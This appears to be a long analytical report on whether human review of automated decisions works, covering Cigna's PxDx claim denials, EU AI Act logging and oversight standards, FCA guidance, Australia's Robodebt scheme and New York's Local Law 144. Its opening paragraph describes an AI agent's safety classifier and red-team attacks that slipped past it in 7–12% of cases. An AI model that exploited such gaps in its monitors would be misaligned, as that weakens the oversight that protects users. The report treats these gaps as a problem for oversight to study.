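Auto mode replaces approval of each step with limits set in advance. Its classifier blocks actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment, and control returns to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Somebody still has to oversee the classifier, because it makes mistakes. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples, it missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

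### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, had doctors sign its refusals to pay claims. In its process, called PxDx for "procedure to diagnosis", software reads the codes for the treatment and the patient's condition on a doctor's bill, then checks whether the condition is on Cigna's list of those for which the treatment is medically necessary. If it is, Cigna pays; otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by the company, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

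In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One director had refused 121,000. Former Cigna doctors described signing refusals in batches of 50 without opening a patient's file. At that average, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time. At the loan officers' 86 seconds each, they would take about 7,200 hours, or more than 20 doctors working full time for the two months.

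Cigna called the story "riddled with factual errors". It says PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, pays 94% of the claims it checks automatically, and runs after treatment, so nobody goes without care. A doctor whose claim fails can correct the code and resubmit, or appeal. Cigna describes the technology as simple code-matching without algorithms or AI, and in its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another figure. It said directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal.

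Whether PxDx counts as AI hardly matters here, because the bank's rules engine is no more sophisticated and the officer is in the same position. Cigna's better argument is that a doctor doesn't need the patient's file to check whether a code is on a list, and that a second or two may be enough. But that check only confirms that the software compared two codes correctly, which it almost always does. The likely errors are a wrong code on the bill or a patient whose circumstances the list doesn't cover, and somebody has to open the file to find them.

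Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and his own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not medically necessary. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

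Of the four conditions, the directors had causal power, since they could decline to sign. By the former employees' accounts, they lacked epistemic access. Their intentions are harder to judge, because Cigna sent them monthly scorecards of how many PxDx cases they had handled but insists that they have no incentive to deny claims. Appeals were unlikely to make up for a weak first review, because Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal.

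Members sued in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case go ahead. Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms entitling them to the money. He allowed a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to members by using PxDx when their plans promised a decision by a medical director. Courthouse News reported his view that having a director who merely "pushes the button" would conflict with the plain language of the plan. He did not find that this had happened, because a judge assumes at that stage that the plaintiffs' account is true.

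Three of the six plaintiffs could not pursue the claims about PxDx. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx refusal produces a particular letter and that none of the three had received one, and they had no evidence to the contrary. Patients can rarely tell how an insurer reached a refusal, so the insurer's own records settled the question.

One more plaintiff left the case under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August, leaving two. In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) of 24 August, the parties reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and asked for a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs' request to represent everyone affected. The trial is currently set for 30 November 2027. A similar case in Connecticut shares documents and witnesses with this one. The California court has not yet ruled on whether the reviews were adequate.

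### Green's argument that oversight rules can do harm

If the plaintiffs are right, a rule that required a doctor's involvement mainly produced signatures. Ben Green made a general argument of this kind about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). It runs in four steps:

1. Policies allow public bodies to use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
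2. People cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them. They follow bad advice and override good advice.
3. The condition therefore does not remove the risk of inaccurate or unfair decisions.
4. It nevertheless reassures officials and the public, who examine the algorithm less closely, and it lets the agency avoid answering for the harm.

A rule meant to restrain flawed algorithms ends up helping agencies adopt them. According to Sterz and colleagues, Green wants evidence that people can oversee a system before any policy relies on them to do it.

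Sterz and colleagues reply mainly to the second step. They accept that the research is mixed, but cite cases in which operators did find a system's errors, and work on training and design that helped them. This weakens the claim that oversight generally fails, but not Green's demand for evidence, because an agency still has to find out whether its own reviewers resemble the successful operators or Anthropic's testers.

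Oversight also gives people a way to challenge a decision. An applicant who phones the bank about her payslip gives the officer information that no earlier reviewer had looked at, and she needs someone with the power to act on it. Green's evidence is about people checking a machine's advice, so we can infer little from it about how well they handle complaints. Van Terheyden got his money back because a person read his file. His case is a good reason to keep people in charge of appeals, but not to count a weak first review as a safeguard.

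The fourth step is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe what agencies would have adopted without the rules. Some might have used the same algorithms with no reviewer. PxDx fits Green's description fairly well. A former executive who helped conceive it told ProPublica that it might fall into "a legal gray zone" and that the company's lawyers had approved it. But Cigna is a private insurer, and one company's history can't show how governments behave.

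Lawmakers can narrow the loophole by counting a review only if the human involvement is meaningful. Britain applies this test to automated decisions, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. Either rule would answer much of Green's objection if regulators asked for reviewers' measured hit rates instead of accepting a job description.

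### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The evidence is strongest for fewer, better-chosen reviews. Anthropic's testers got worse at reviewing as requests piled up, and its users pushed back far more often on occasional plans than on constant requests. Sterz and colleagues also cite work in which the software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. The software decides alone when the set has one answer and asks a person when it has several. On some tasks, having people choose only from these sets made the combined decisions more accurate. Evidence for dividing the work in advance is thinner. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that tried it, and the small average gain could be due to chance.

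If a filter sent officers 200 of the bank's 1,000 files, including 16 of the 20 wrong ones, they would have 432 seconds for each file. At the old hit rate of 60%, they would catch fewer than 10 errors, compared with 12 when they reviewed everything. They would catch more errors than before only if the extra time raised the hit rate above 75%, although false alarms would fall from 98 to about 18 either way.

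If the bank reviews the files its software is least certain about, it will miss the refused applicant. A filter that compares the software's reading of her income with the figure she typed would pick her out.

Planting test errors among real files is the best way to measure how well reviewers catch errors. The bank can't calculate its hit rate from ordinary files because it doesn't know which 8 errors got through. It could add 50 old applications a month with one figure changed, and remove them before any letter goes out. If the officers caught 30, the best estimate of the hit rate would be 60%, with a plausible range of about 46% to 74%. Anthropic did essentially the same thing with its dangerous command. It is less certain whether planted errors also make people better reviewers. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which practice with a system's errors helped people recognise them later,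 but also report that training has had inconsistent benefits.

Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Someone who has already seen a high risk score tends to notice the facts that fit it. According to Sterz and colleagues, making people think about a case first seems to reduce this effect in part, although it also makes them like the system less. At 86 seconds a file, officers don't have time for a full independent assessment of every loan, but an officer could type in the income from the payslip before the screen shows the software's reading. At about 15 seconds each, 1,000 payslips would take a little over four hours, or about a sixth of the three officers' combined day. Reading payslips is the one part of the job that she probably does better than the machine, and a program could then compare the two figures, such as 3,200 and 2,300, without relying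 on her attention.

Real authority to stop the system has the least experimental support as a way of catching errors. *Don't blame me* shows that it affects how people see their role, and Sterz and colleagues argue for causal power on conceptual grounds. It is still indispensable, because flagging an error protects nobody if the outcome stays the same. The bank can make the authority easier to use by asking for a short reason for every decision, so that overriding takes no more effort than confirming. The authority should also extend beyond the single file, so that an officer who finds three misread payslips in one morning can have all payslips sent to staff until the vendor has explained what changed.

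## What the law and technical standards specify

So far the bank has decided for itself what to log and how its officers review cases. The EU's AI Act will limit that freedom for high-risk systems, which include software for assessing people's creditworthiness. The Act sets out the purposes of logging, technical standards describe how to achieve those purposes, and the company that builds the system writes the log specification.

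### Four articles of the AI Act

| Article | Duty | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 12, for providers | Build the system so that it can record events automatically over its lifetime | Which events, which details, what format |
| 14, for providers | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes knowing its limits, staying aware of automation bias, overriding or reversing an output, and stopping the system | How long a review should take and how many errors reviewers should catch |
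| 19, for providers | Keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months | How much longer than six months |
| 26, for deployers | Follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and keep the logs they control for at least six months | How much training and authority is enough |

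According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking faces out of a crowd, and not for other uses such as credit scoring. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, logs for remote biometric identification must show when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

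If the bank built its own scoring model, it is both provider and deployer and has all the duties in the table. Having an officer confirm each refusal probably doesn't change this. The Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft guidance, a hiring tool can still be high-risk when a human formally makes the final decision, because the classification depends on the tool's actual influence.

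Articles 12 and 19 may not apply to the vendor. The Act exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, and its preamble gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data, which fairly describes reading an income off a payslip. The exemption doesn't cover profiling, so the scoring model doesn't qualify. If the exemption covers the payslip reader, the vendor could go on deleting its logs after 30 days. But the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers that secures the information and access it needs to comply, so the bank would have to obtain the vendor's records through a contract.

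Keeping logs for six months would be long enough for an applicant who complains on day 40, but not for one who learns of the error a year later. Banks may have to keep logs for longer, because the Act makes the logs part of the documentation that financial law already requires. Authorities can request a provider's logs, but the applicant has no such right under these four articles and would rely on an explanation under Article 86 or her data protection rights.

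### The draft standard on logging

The European Commission describes harmonised standards as translations of legal requirements into technical specifications. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, write them at the Commission's request. Companies don't have to follow them, but once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement.

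CEN-CENELEC's draft logging standard, *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1, 2026), went out for comment in May 2026 and may change. For the purposes of Article 12, it defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from a system's logs how the system was functioning, well enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

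This definition covers less than the ability to reconstruct how an organisation reached a decision and under whose authority. The scoring model could easily meet it, because the approved version ran and scored a loan applicant as intended. It is better suited to catching an unannounced change like the vendor's, provided the payslip reader counts as part of the high-risk system.

An "event" under the draft is any change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not happen. A refusal letter that goes out without an officer's confirmation could therefore be an event. The draft gives examples of changes to log: in inputs, in performance and accuracy, in security status, and in the storage and quality of data. It then groups the events by what they are for:

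- analysing situations that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights
- spotting a possible substantial modification of the system
- monitoring the system after it goes on the market
- helping the deployer monitor its operation

Remote biometric identification has its own clause. For everything else, the provider uses the hazardous situations in its risk assessment and a table of traceability levels to work out which additional requirements apply. For example, if the harm from any of these situations is irreversible, the provider must keep logs until people can identify and attribute the harm.

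Suppose the bank lists "refusal based on a wrong income" as a hazardous situation. A wrongful refusal might count as harm, because the draft's definition includes economic interference with fundamental rights. But the bank could call the harm reversible because the applicant can apply again, and then irreversibility would not be a ground for the longer retention period. An applicant who lost the flat she was about to buy would disagree, but she has no part in the assessment.

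### ISO/IEC 24970 and the missing schema

The European draft relies on an international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, for much of its technical detail. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) describes a deliberate division of labour in which the international committee writes the specification and the European standard ties it to the AI Act. Smith reported in June 2026 that the international text had reached its final draft. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* entry still listed it at that stage in early September, and ISO does not appear to have published it since.

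In CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the version that went to a vote in November 2025, a log entry can include a time, an identifier for its source, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity level. Events in three areas can trigger an entry: the system's operation, such as an error or the outcome of a user's request; automated monitoring, such as a check that finds the model's performance drifting; and human oversight. The logging component has no fixed structure, and the data structure in the annex is only an example.

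The provider must explain in its technical documentation the criteria it uses to decide which events are relevant and which of those to log, and must specify the data structures it uses. The bank can design its own log format if it justifies the choice in writing. *appliedAI Institute's Record keeping*, a guide for engineers, suggests going through the risks one by one, asking developers whether existing logs would reveal each of them, and weighing the cost of any new log against its benefit.

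Likewise, the draft requires links between entries only if they are necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. A bank that doesn't regard misread payslips as a risk has no clear duty under this clause to link the score to the payslip reading.

The drafters give a good reason for this flexibility in their introduction, which is that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. The European draft therefore includes a clause on continually reassessing which events to log. In the loan process, reassessment would probably begin after somebody complained about a wrong income figure.

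### What the loan record would have to contain

The bank would still decide most of what goes in the loan record. The table applies if the two logging drafts take effect in roughly their current form and the scoring model is the only high-risk system.

| Part of the loan record | Status |
|---|---|
| Time, and the component that wrote the entry | Compulsory on VDE's reading of the international draft |
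| Version of the scoring model | Compulsory in effect, since nobody could otherwise check that the approved version ran |
| Income used and resulting score | The bank decides on the basis of risk and must justify leaving them out |
| Link from the score to the payslip reading | Compulsory only if necessary, relevant and feasible |
| Version of the payslip reader | Depends on the contract with the vendor |
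| Cut-off and rule | Probably the bank's choice, because software that only applies rules written by people generally falls outside the Act's definition of AI |
| Officer's identity | VDE lists user identifiers "where privacy permits"; the Act names reviewers only for biometric identification |
| What was on the officer's screen, and her reason | The bank's choice |

VDE's summary does not separate the information the draft requires from the information it recommends, so even the first row may include more than the draft requires. A log with only the first two rows would show that the right scoring model ran at 14:06 and would satisfy much of the draft's definition of traceability, but it would not contain the figure of 2,300.

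However, the bank can't treat the remaining rows as purely optional. Once it has listed a wrong income as a risk, it will struggle to justify logging neither the income nor its source. The contents of the record therefore depend on how well someone anticipated the failure. The lightweight records of the Decision Event Schema have the same weakness.

### The standard on human oversight

CEN and CENELEC are drafting prEN 18229-3, a companion standard for Article 14. The German standards institute, DIN, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and set a comment deadline of 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

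The DIN contents list shows three categories of measures: retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. The officer's work is probably closest to retrospective review, since she acts after the software produces its proposal. Other clauses cover reaction time, overload, and functions that let a person disregard, override or reverse an output. The rest set limits on the remaining risk and conditions for measures that the provider leaves to the deployer.

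The clause on testing for automation bias could matter most. Article 14 only requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias. If the final version of the clause requires providers to plant errors and count how many reviewers catch, regulators will have a measure of whether oversight works. Testing only whether reviewers know what automation bias is would be much less useful.

The drafts are hard for outsiders to examine. DIN sells the English text of the logging draft from DIN|90.50 euros

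 and that of the oversight draft from 105.20 euros. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies develop AI standards, as the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports.

### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring, and a year later for AI in regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the lawmakers justified the delay in the preamble by saying that the standards and the national authorities were behind schedule.

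| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 19 October 2026 | The Commission announces the first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286, on quality management |
| 30 May 2027 | Listed publication date of the logging standard |
| 14 June 2027 | Listed publication date of the European version of ISO/IEC 24970 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to listed uses, including credit scoring and recruitment |
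| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts |

If the logging standard appears on time, the bank will have about six months to apply it. The presumption of conformity will apply later, once the Commission has published the reference to the standard. The risk management standard that the logging draft refers to was also still out for comment in May 2026. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards are not ready, and the bank would then have to show compliance by other means.

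A high-risk system already in use before the relevant date generally falls under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that introduces its scoring model in 2026 and does not change it might therefore never have to meet the logging requirements. To rely on this exemption, the bank has to know whether the design has changed, which it cannot tell from an unchanged version name.

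### The FCA's use of existing rules

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, has chosen not to write rules specifically for AI. Firms are to apply existing rules instead. These include the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers, and a rule that makes named senior managers answerable for their areas of the business. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement.

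This approach avoids some of the AI Act's problems with definitions. HSF Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) reports that the FCA's paper covers tools supplied by a third party, embedded in another system, or used by staff to support decisions. It would cover a British bank's payslip reader whether or not the reader was high-risk. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) notes that firms cannot pass their responsibility to a vendor, so the bank would also answer for the wrong income figure.

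The FCA gives much less guidance on what to record. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA wants meaningful human oversight rather than a box-ticking exercise, but the paper adds no rules. The FCA found that some firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI, which left gaps in auditability and documentation. Its 20 short case studies illustrate these points but don't show how common the gaps are.

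MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026) describes the FCA's work with around 140 firms in 2025, which found it hard to assess whether suppliers' AI fitted their own risk frameworks. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, a response from an industry body, asks for targeted clarity on how existing rules apply to complex supply chains. Some of the body's members wanted non-binding examples, while others wanted any clarification to rest on evidence of a clearly defined problem.

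### Open-ended rules or a prescribed format

The best argument for open-ended rules is that they cover very different systems. For example, the sensor readings that matter for a lift are irrelevant to a loan decision. Formats also become outdated quickly, as OpenTelemetry's renamed fields show, and a company that has to fill in a fixed form may do so without thinking about its own risks.

But variety across sectors is only a reason not to use one format for everybody. Loan decisions are much alike because every lender uses an income, a credit history and some rule for refusing. Lenders also face less uncertainty about what to log than the ISO drafters' general remark suggests. A bank may not know in advance which unusual event will matter, but it knows it will need the figures it used.

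Supporters of a prescribed format can point out that open rules let the company under scrutiny choose the evidence. Open rules also leave each bank to negotiate with its vendors alone, and a small bank may get nothing. Common reporting rules made the American audit trail for share orders possible, and the fixed categories in the EU's content moderation database let researchers check platforms' statements against their own totals.

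Both examples also have drawbacks. The audit trail was slow and expensive to build, and many moderation entries follow the required format but explain almost nothing. A compulsory field for the payslip reader's version would be just as uninformative unless the rule also required an identifier that changes whenever the system's behaviour could change.

It seems better to require a short list of records for each kind of decision and leave everything else to risk assessment. For lending, the list could consist of the personal data used, the source of each item, identifiers for the models that meet that condition, the result, and the person who confirmed it. Banks could store these records in any format, as long as they could export them in a common one. The AI Act already does something similar for biometric identification, requiring a few items and leaving the rest open. Nobody has tested such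 a list on real loan disputes, so a supervisor should try it with a few banks before requiring it of all of them.

Financial supervisors are well placed to run that trial because they already inspect lenders' files. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, will also supervise AI in regulated financial services under the Act, according to The Legal 500. Supervisors could ask a few banks to reconstruct old refusals from the core alone and see which ones the banks could not explain.

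## Why governance stays outside daily decisions

A bank can write good rules for its records and reviews and still wrongly refuse an application. Suppose the bank had an AI policy, a register of its models, a governance committee that met every quarter and a yearly review. None of these would have played a part in deciding the application, and the committee would have learned of the vendor's change only if somebody had told it. Researchers and practitioners have offered at least six explanations for why governance stays separate from daily decisions.

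### Six explanations

One explanation is that organisations register models individually, although decisions come from several systems working in sequence. The bank's register lists the scoring model, but the payslip reader appears only in a list of software contracts, and the rules engine is missing because nobody thinks of it as AI. Lowenstein Sandler's *Project Zero for AI Governance*, an article by an American law firm, describes a customer service process in which one tool drafts replies, another decides which customers have priority, and a third pays refunds. Few companies would register the three as one system, but together they determine who gets money back. If this explanation is right, organisations with complete registers will still be unable to reconstruct decisions, and the problems will arise where components meet. Solozobov gives an example from fraud detection, where a model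 gives a payment a score of 0.72 and a rule sends payments to a reviewer only from 0.75. The score and the rule may sit in separate logs that the company keeps for different lengths of time. Solozobov reasons from how such systems are built, and the law firm relies on what its staff saw and heard at a security trade conference, so neither measured how common the problem is.

Another explanation is timing. The bank reviews its systems once a year, but the vendor can change its model in any week. If the change comes at a random moment, the next review is six months away on average, and the changed model will have read about 180,000 payslips by then. With weekly reviews, it would have read about 3,500. If timing is the main problem, failures should follow changes, and systems that rarely change should be well governed.

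Legal and engineering staff may also use the same words for different things. The bank's lawyer may take a "review" to mean that someone with authority considered the applicant's circumstances, while an engineer may take it to mean that a database field changed from "proposed" to "confirmed". Both could truthfully tell the committee that the bank reviews every refusal. If this explanation is right, the mistakes are honest and should disappear once the two compare definitions. The ICO's report on recruitment seems to fit, since the regulator disagreed with many employers who thought their tools only supported human decisions. But that view also benefited the employers, so it is hard to tell whether they were confused or chose the interpretation that suited them.

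In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, and that following these structures strictly would often get in the way of the work. Organisations therefore keep the structures separate from the work, avoid close inspection and rely on everybody's good faith. Meyer and Rowan called this separation decoupling. An AI ethics board, for example, can reassure customers and investors whether or not it ever stops a project. If AI governance is decoupled in this way, we would expect organisations to produce more documents without changing how they work, and to avoid checking the documents against the work.

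Studies of accidents suggest that practice can also drift from the rules without anyone intending it. Scott Snook examined how American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. He blamed "practical drift", in which each unit gradually adapted the procedures to its own needs until the units no longer worked together safely. Diane Vaughan found that, before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA had come to accept damage to the rocket seals as normal because earlier flights had survived it. Erik Hollnagel distinguishes work as managers imagine it from work as people do it. If the gap between them arises through drift, it should start small and grow. The testers in Anthropic's experiment fit this pattern over hours instead of years, refusing fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

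The last explanation is that the people responsible for governance lack power over deadlines and budgets. The bank's compliance officer can ask for a daily test of the payslip reader, but the head of lending decides whether to pay for it and whether to delay a launch. If this is right, investigators should find written warnings from before the failure and evidence that the work continued until somebody with more power stepped in.

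### Where the Robodebt warnings went

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated process to reclaim welfare payments from people it suspected of having under-reported their wages. The scheme became known as Robodebt. It recovered more than 750 million Australian dollars from nearly 400,000 people by an unlawful method, as SBS reported. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that heard 115 witnesses, reported in July 2023 and referred six people to the country's anti-corruption body. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method:

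1. The program took a person's wages for the whole year from the tax office.
2. It divided them by 26, the number of fortnights in a year.
3. It compared this average with the wages she had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, the agency invited her to prove that she had not under-reported.
5. If she could not, the agency demanded repayment.

Suppose a woman earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no wages. The program would assume she had earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight of the year, so she would appear to have hidden 13,000 dollars over her 13 fortnights on benefits.

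Anyone can check Robodebt's calculation on paper, so an opaque model cannot be the reason the scheme lasted four years. The scheme used fixed rules, which Solozobov ranks as the easiest kind of automation to govern because the same rules and inputs always produce the same decision.

The government also had early warnings. The Department of Human Services paid the benefits and designed the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy. In November 2014 Social Services received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation". According to the Law Society Journal, the inquiry found no evidence that anyone passed this advice on to Human Services at the time. In the same year Tenille Collins, an assistant director at Human Services, had reservations about putting the proposal forward without testing (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice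 in the robodebt royal commission final report*).

Early in 2015, officials at Social Services told Human Services that the scheme might need new legislation. But the proposal that a Cabinet committee approved on 25 March mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a general manager at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services staff by telling them that the scheme would not use averaging. Ministers were unlikely to notice the omissions because the scheme was one of 51 proposals from a single portfolio, and the committee worked from summaries and usually paid little attention to the full proposals attached.

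By the end of 2016 the scheme was drawing heavy public criticism, and the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, opened an inquiry. Social Services obtained new legal advice that defended averaging as a last resort. The advice cited no legislation or case law and contradicted the advice of 2014, according to Lawyers Weekly. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a second senior official, this one at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman or tried to. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme was consistent with the legislation but did not address whether averaging was lawful.

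In 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz prepared draft advice that the method was not legal. According to The Canberra Times, Allyson Essex, then a branch manager at Social Services, testified that she told a deputy secretary about the advice and that he replied, "it's really clear that it's legal". The advice remained a draft. The tribunal that hears welfare appeals had meanwhile set aside some of the debts, but it did not publish its first-level decisions, so one person's win did little to help others.

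Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019. In March, a government solicitor advised Human Services that the scheme was probably unlawful, and the department dropped her $40,000 debt. This avoided a court ruling on averaging, according to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022). In September, the Solicitor-General, who gives the government its most authoritative legal opinions, advised that aspects of the averaging broke the law. In November, five years after the first advice, the government stopped raising debts solely on the basis of averages.

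The National Anti-Corruption Commission attributed the first official's conduct mainly to his branch's ignorance of social security law, its failure to involve the department's lawyers properly, a rushed timetable, and unreasonable pressure from a superior to deliver. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) records the Royal Commissioner's dismay at how far public servants would go to oblige ministers who wanted savings. Officials expected the scheme to save about one billion dollars.

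The pressure did not require an order from the top. The National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared the four other people, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet. It accepted his evidence that he had never said he wanted to avoid new legislation. It also quoted Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy, who in 2021 called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that senior people knew it was unlawful. The later findings against two officials show that deception played a part, but most people who let the scheme continue were not found to have lied.

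### Local Law 144 in New York

New York City tried to govern private companies' automated decisions from outside. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers to get an independent audit of certain hiring and promotion tools for race and sex bias every year, publish the results, and tell candidates when they use such a tool. The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the women's impact ratio is 21 ÷ 30 = 0.70, below the 0.80 that American employment lawyers use as a rule of thumb.

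For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found published audits at 18 (4.6%) and notices to candidates at 13 (3.3%).

These figures do not prove that the other employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if an employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The employer judges whether its tool meets this test, so it can decide that its recruiters make the final decision and publish nothing. An outsider then cannot tell whether the company uses no tool, uses one that falls outside the law, or is ignoring the law. The researchers call this "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they did find reported impact ratios above 0.8, and they suggest that employers' discretion may explain this too, since a company with a poor result has an incentive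 to conclude that the law does not apply to it.

In a 2024 study, Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts on the law. They found that the law did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor. This partly supports the explanation based on words, although the words were vague to everyone rather than simply meaning one thing to lawyers and another to engineers.

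In December 2025 the state comptroller, New York State's chief auditor, published an audit of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The audit called enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had looked at 32 companies and found one compliance problem. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to AI Audits USA, a website about AI audits, but nobody has established how many were real.

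The department had relied mainly on complaints and received two in two years. About three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Better call handling would have had a limited effect, because rejected candidates usually don't know that software ranked them. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, by a partner in the 2024 study, concluded that job seekers could not be expected to find or use the notices and audits. The department has since promised more active enforcement.

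The city has similar trouble with its own software. A state audit found in 2023 that the city had no effective framework for governing AI (City & State, 2023). In August 2026, a new state audit criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report their own tools. The city replied that its latest annual list documented a record number of tools (City & State, 2026). Both statements can be true, because a longer list can still omit tools that agencies did not report.

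### What practitioners report

Evidence from inside companies is harder to obtain. A survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues counts against the idea that governance is mostly for show. In the survey, 74% said their organisations kept records to monitor or improve a system's performance, and 65% said they did so to check that it worked correctly. Record-keeping had changed their organisation, said 58 respondents, and 50 of them called the changes positive.

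Only 11% said anyone outside the organisation had ever queried or challenged its records. Many companies therefore seem to keep records that help their own engineers but that no outsider has tested, and it is unclear whether those records would answer an applicant's question.

The survey offers little support for drift. One respondent said evasion of record-keeping had been "a huge one in the beginning" and that some people still dodged the rules, which suggests the gap started wide and narrowed. When respondents described who decides what to record, 48 named management, 21 named specialist departments such as audit, fraud and legal, and 18 named project managers or software engineers. The people who build the systems may therefore have limited influence over the governance rules they must follow. These counts come from optional written answers, and most respondents had five years' experience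 or less, so the survey offers only clues about which explanation is right.

### Which explanations the evidence favours

| Explanation | Robodebt | Local Law 144 and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Registers list models, while decisions run through chains | Doesn't fit: one process, known to the department that ran it | Partly fits: the city's list depends on what agencies report |
| Reviews are too rare | Doesn't fit: the method stayed the same, and a review let it continue | Doesn't fit well: few employers published even one yearly audit |
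| Lawyers and engineers use words differently | Fits poorly: the lawyers were mostly absent | Partly fits: the law's scope was unclear |
| Formal structures are kept apart from the work | Fits: signatures took the place of checking | Fits the enforcement agency better than the employers |
| Practice drifts from procedure | Doesn't fit: the method was unlawful from the start | Cannot be judged: nobody measured compliance over time |
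| Governance staff lack power | Fits: warnings existed, and the scheme continued | Partly fits: the agency could impose fines but rarely looked for breaches |

The evidence favours decoupling and lack of power as explanations, and the two reinforce each other. In Australia the lawyers and middle managers who doubted the scheme could not stop it. Their written advice did not reach those who could, because the formal process accepted a signature in place of an answer. Ministers relied on the heads of departments, who had signed to confirm that the proposal met the requirements. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought that ministers could hardly have worked through so many proposals otherwise. This resembles the reliance on good faith that Meyer and Rowan described, and it made deception easy because nobody had to see the original advice.

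Rank alone was not enough, however. In 2018 the head of Human Services raised concerns about the scheme's legality with her chief counsel, but it continued for another year. New York's enforcement agency could fine employers but rarely found any to fine. In both cases someone had authority but lacked a reliable account of what was happening. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended, among other things, that legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation accompany the proposal to Cabinet, and that officials who leave advice in draft record their reasons. It seems to have concluded that officials could too easily avoid hearing or answering warnings.

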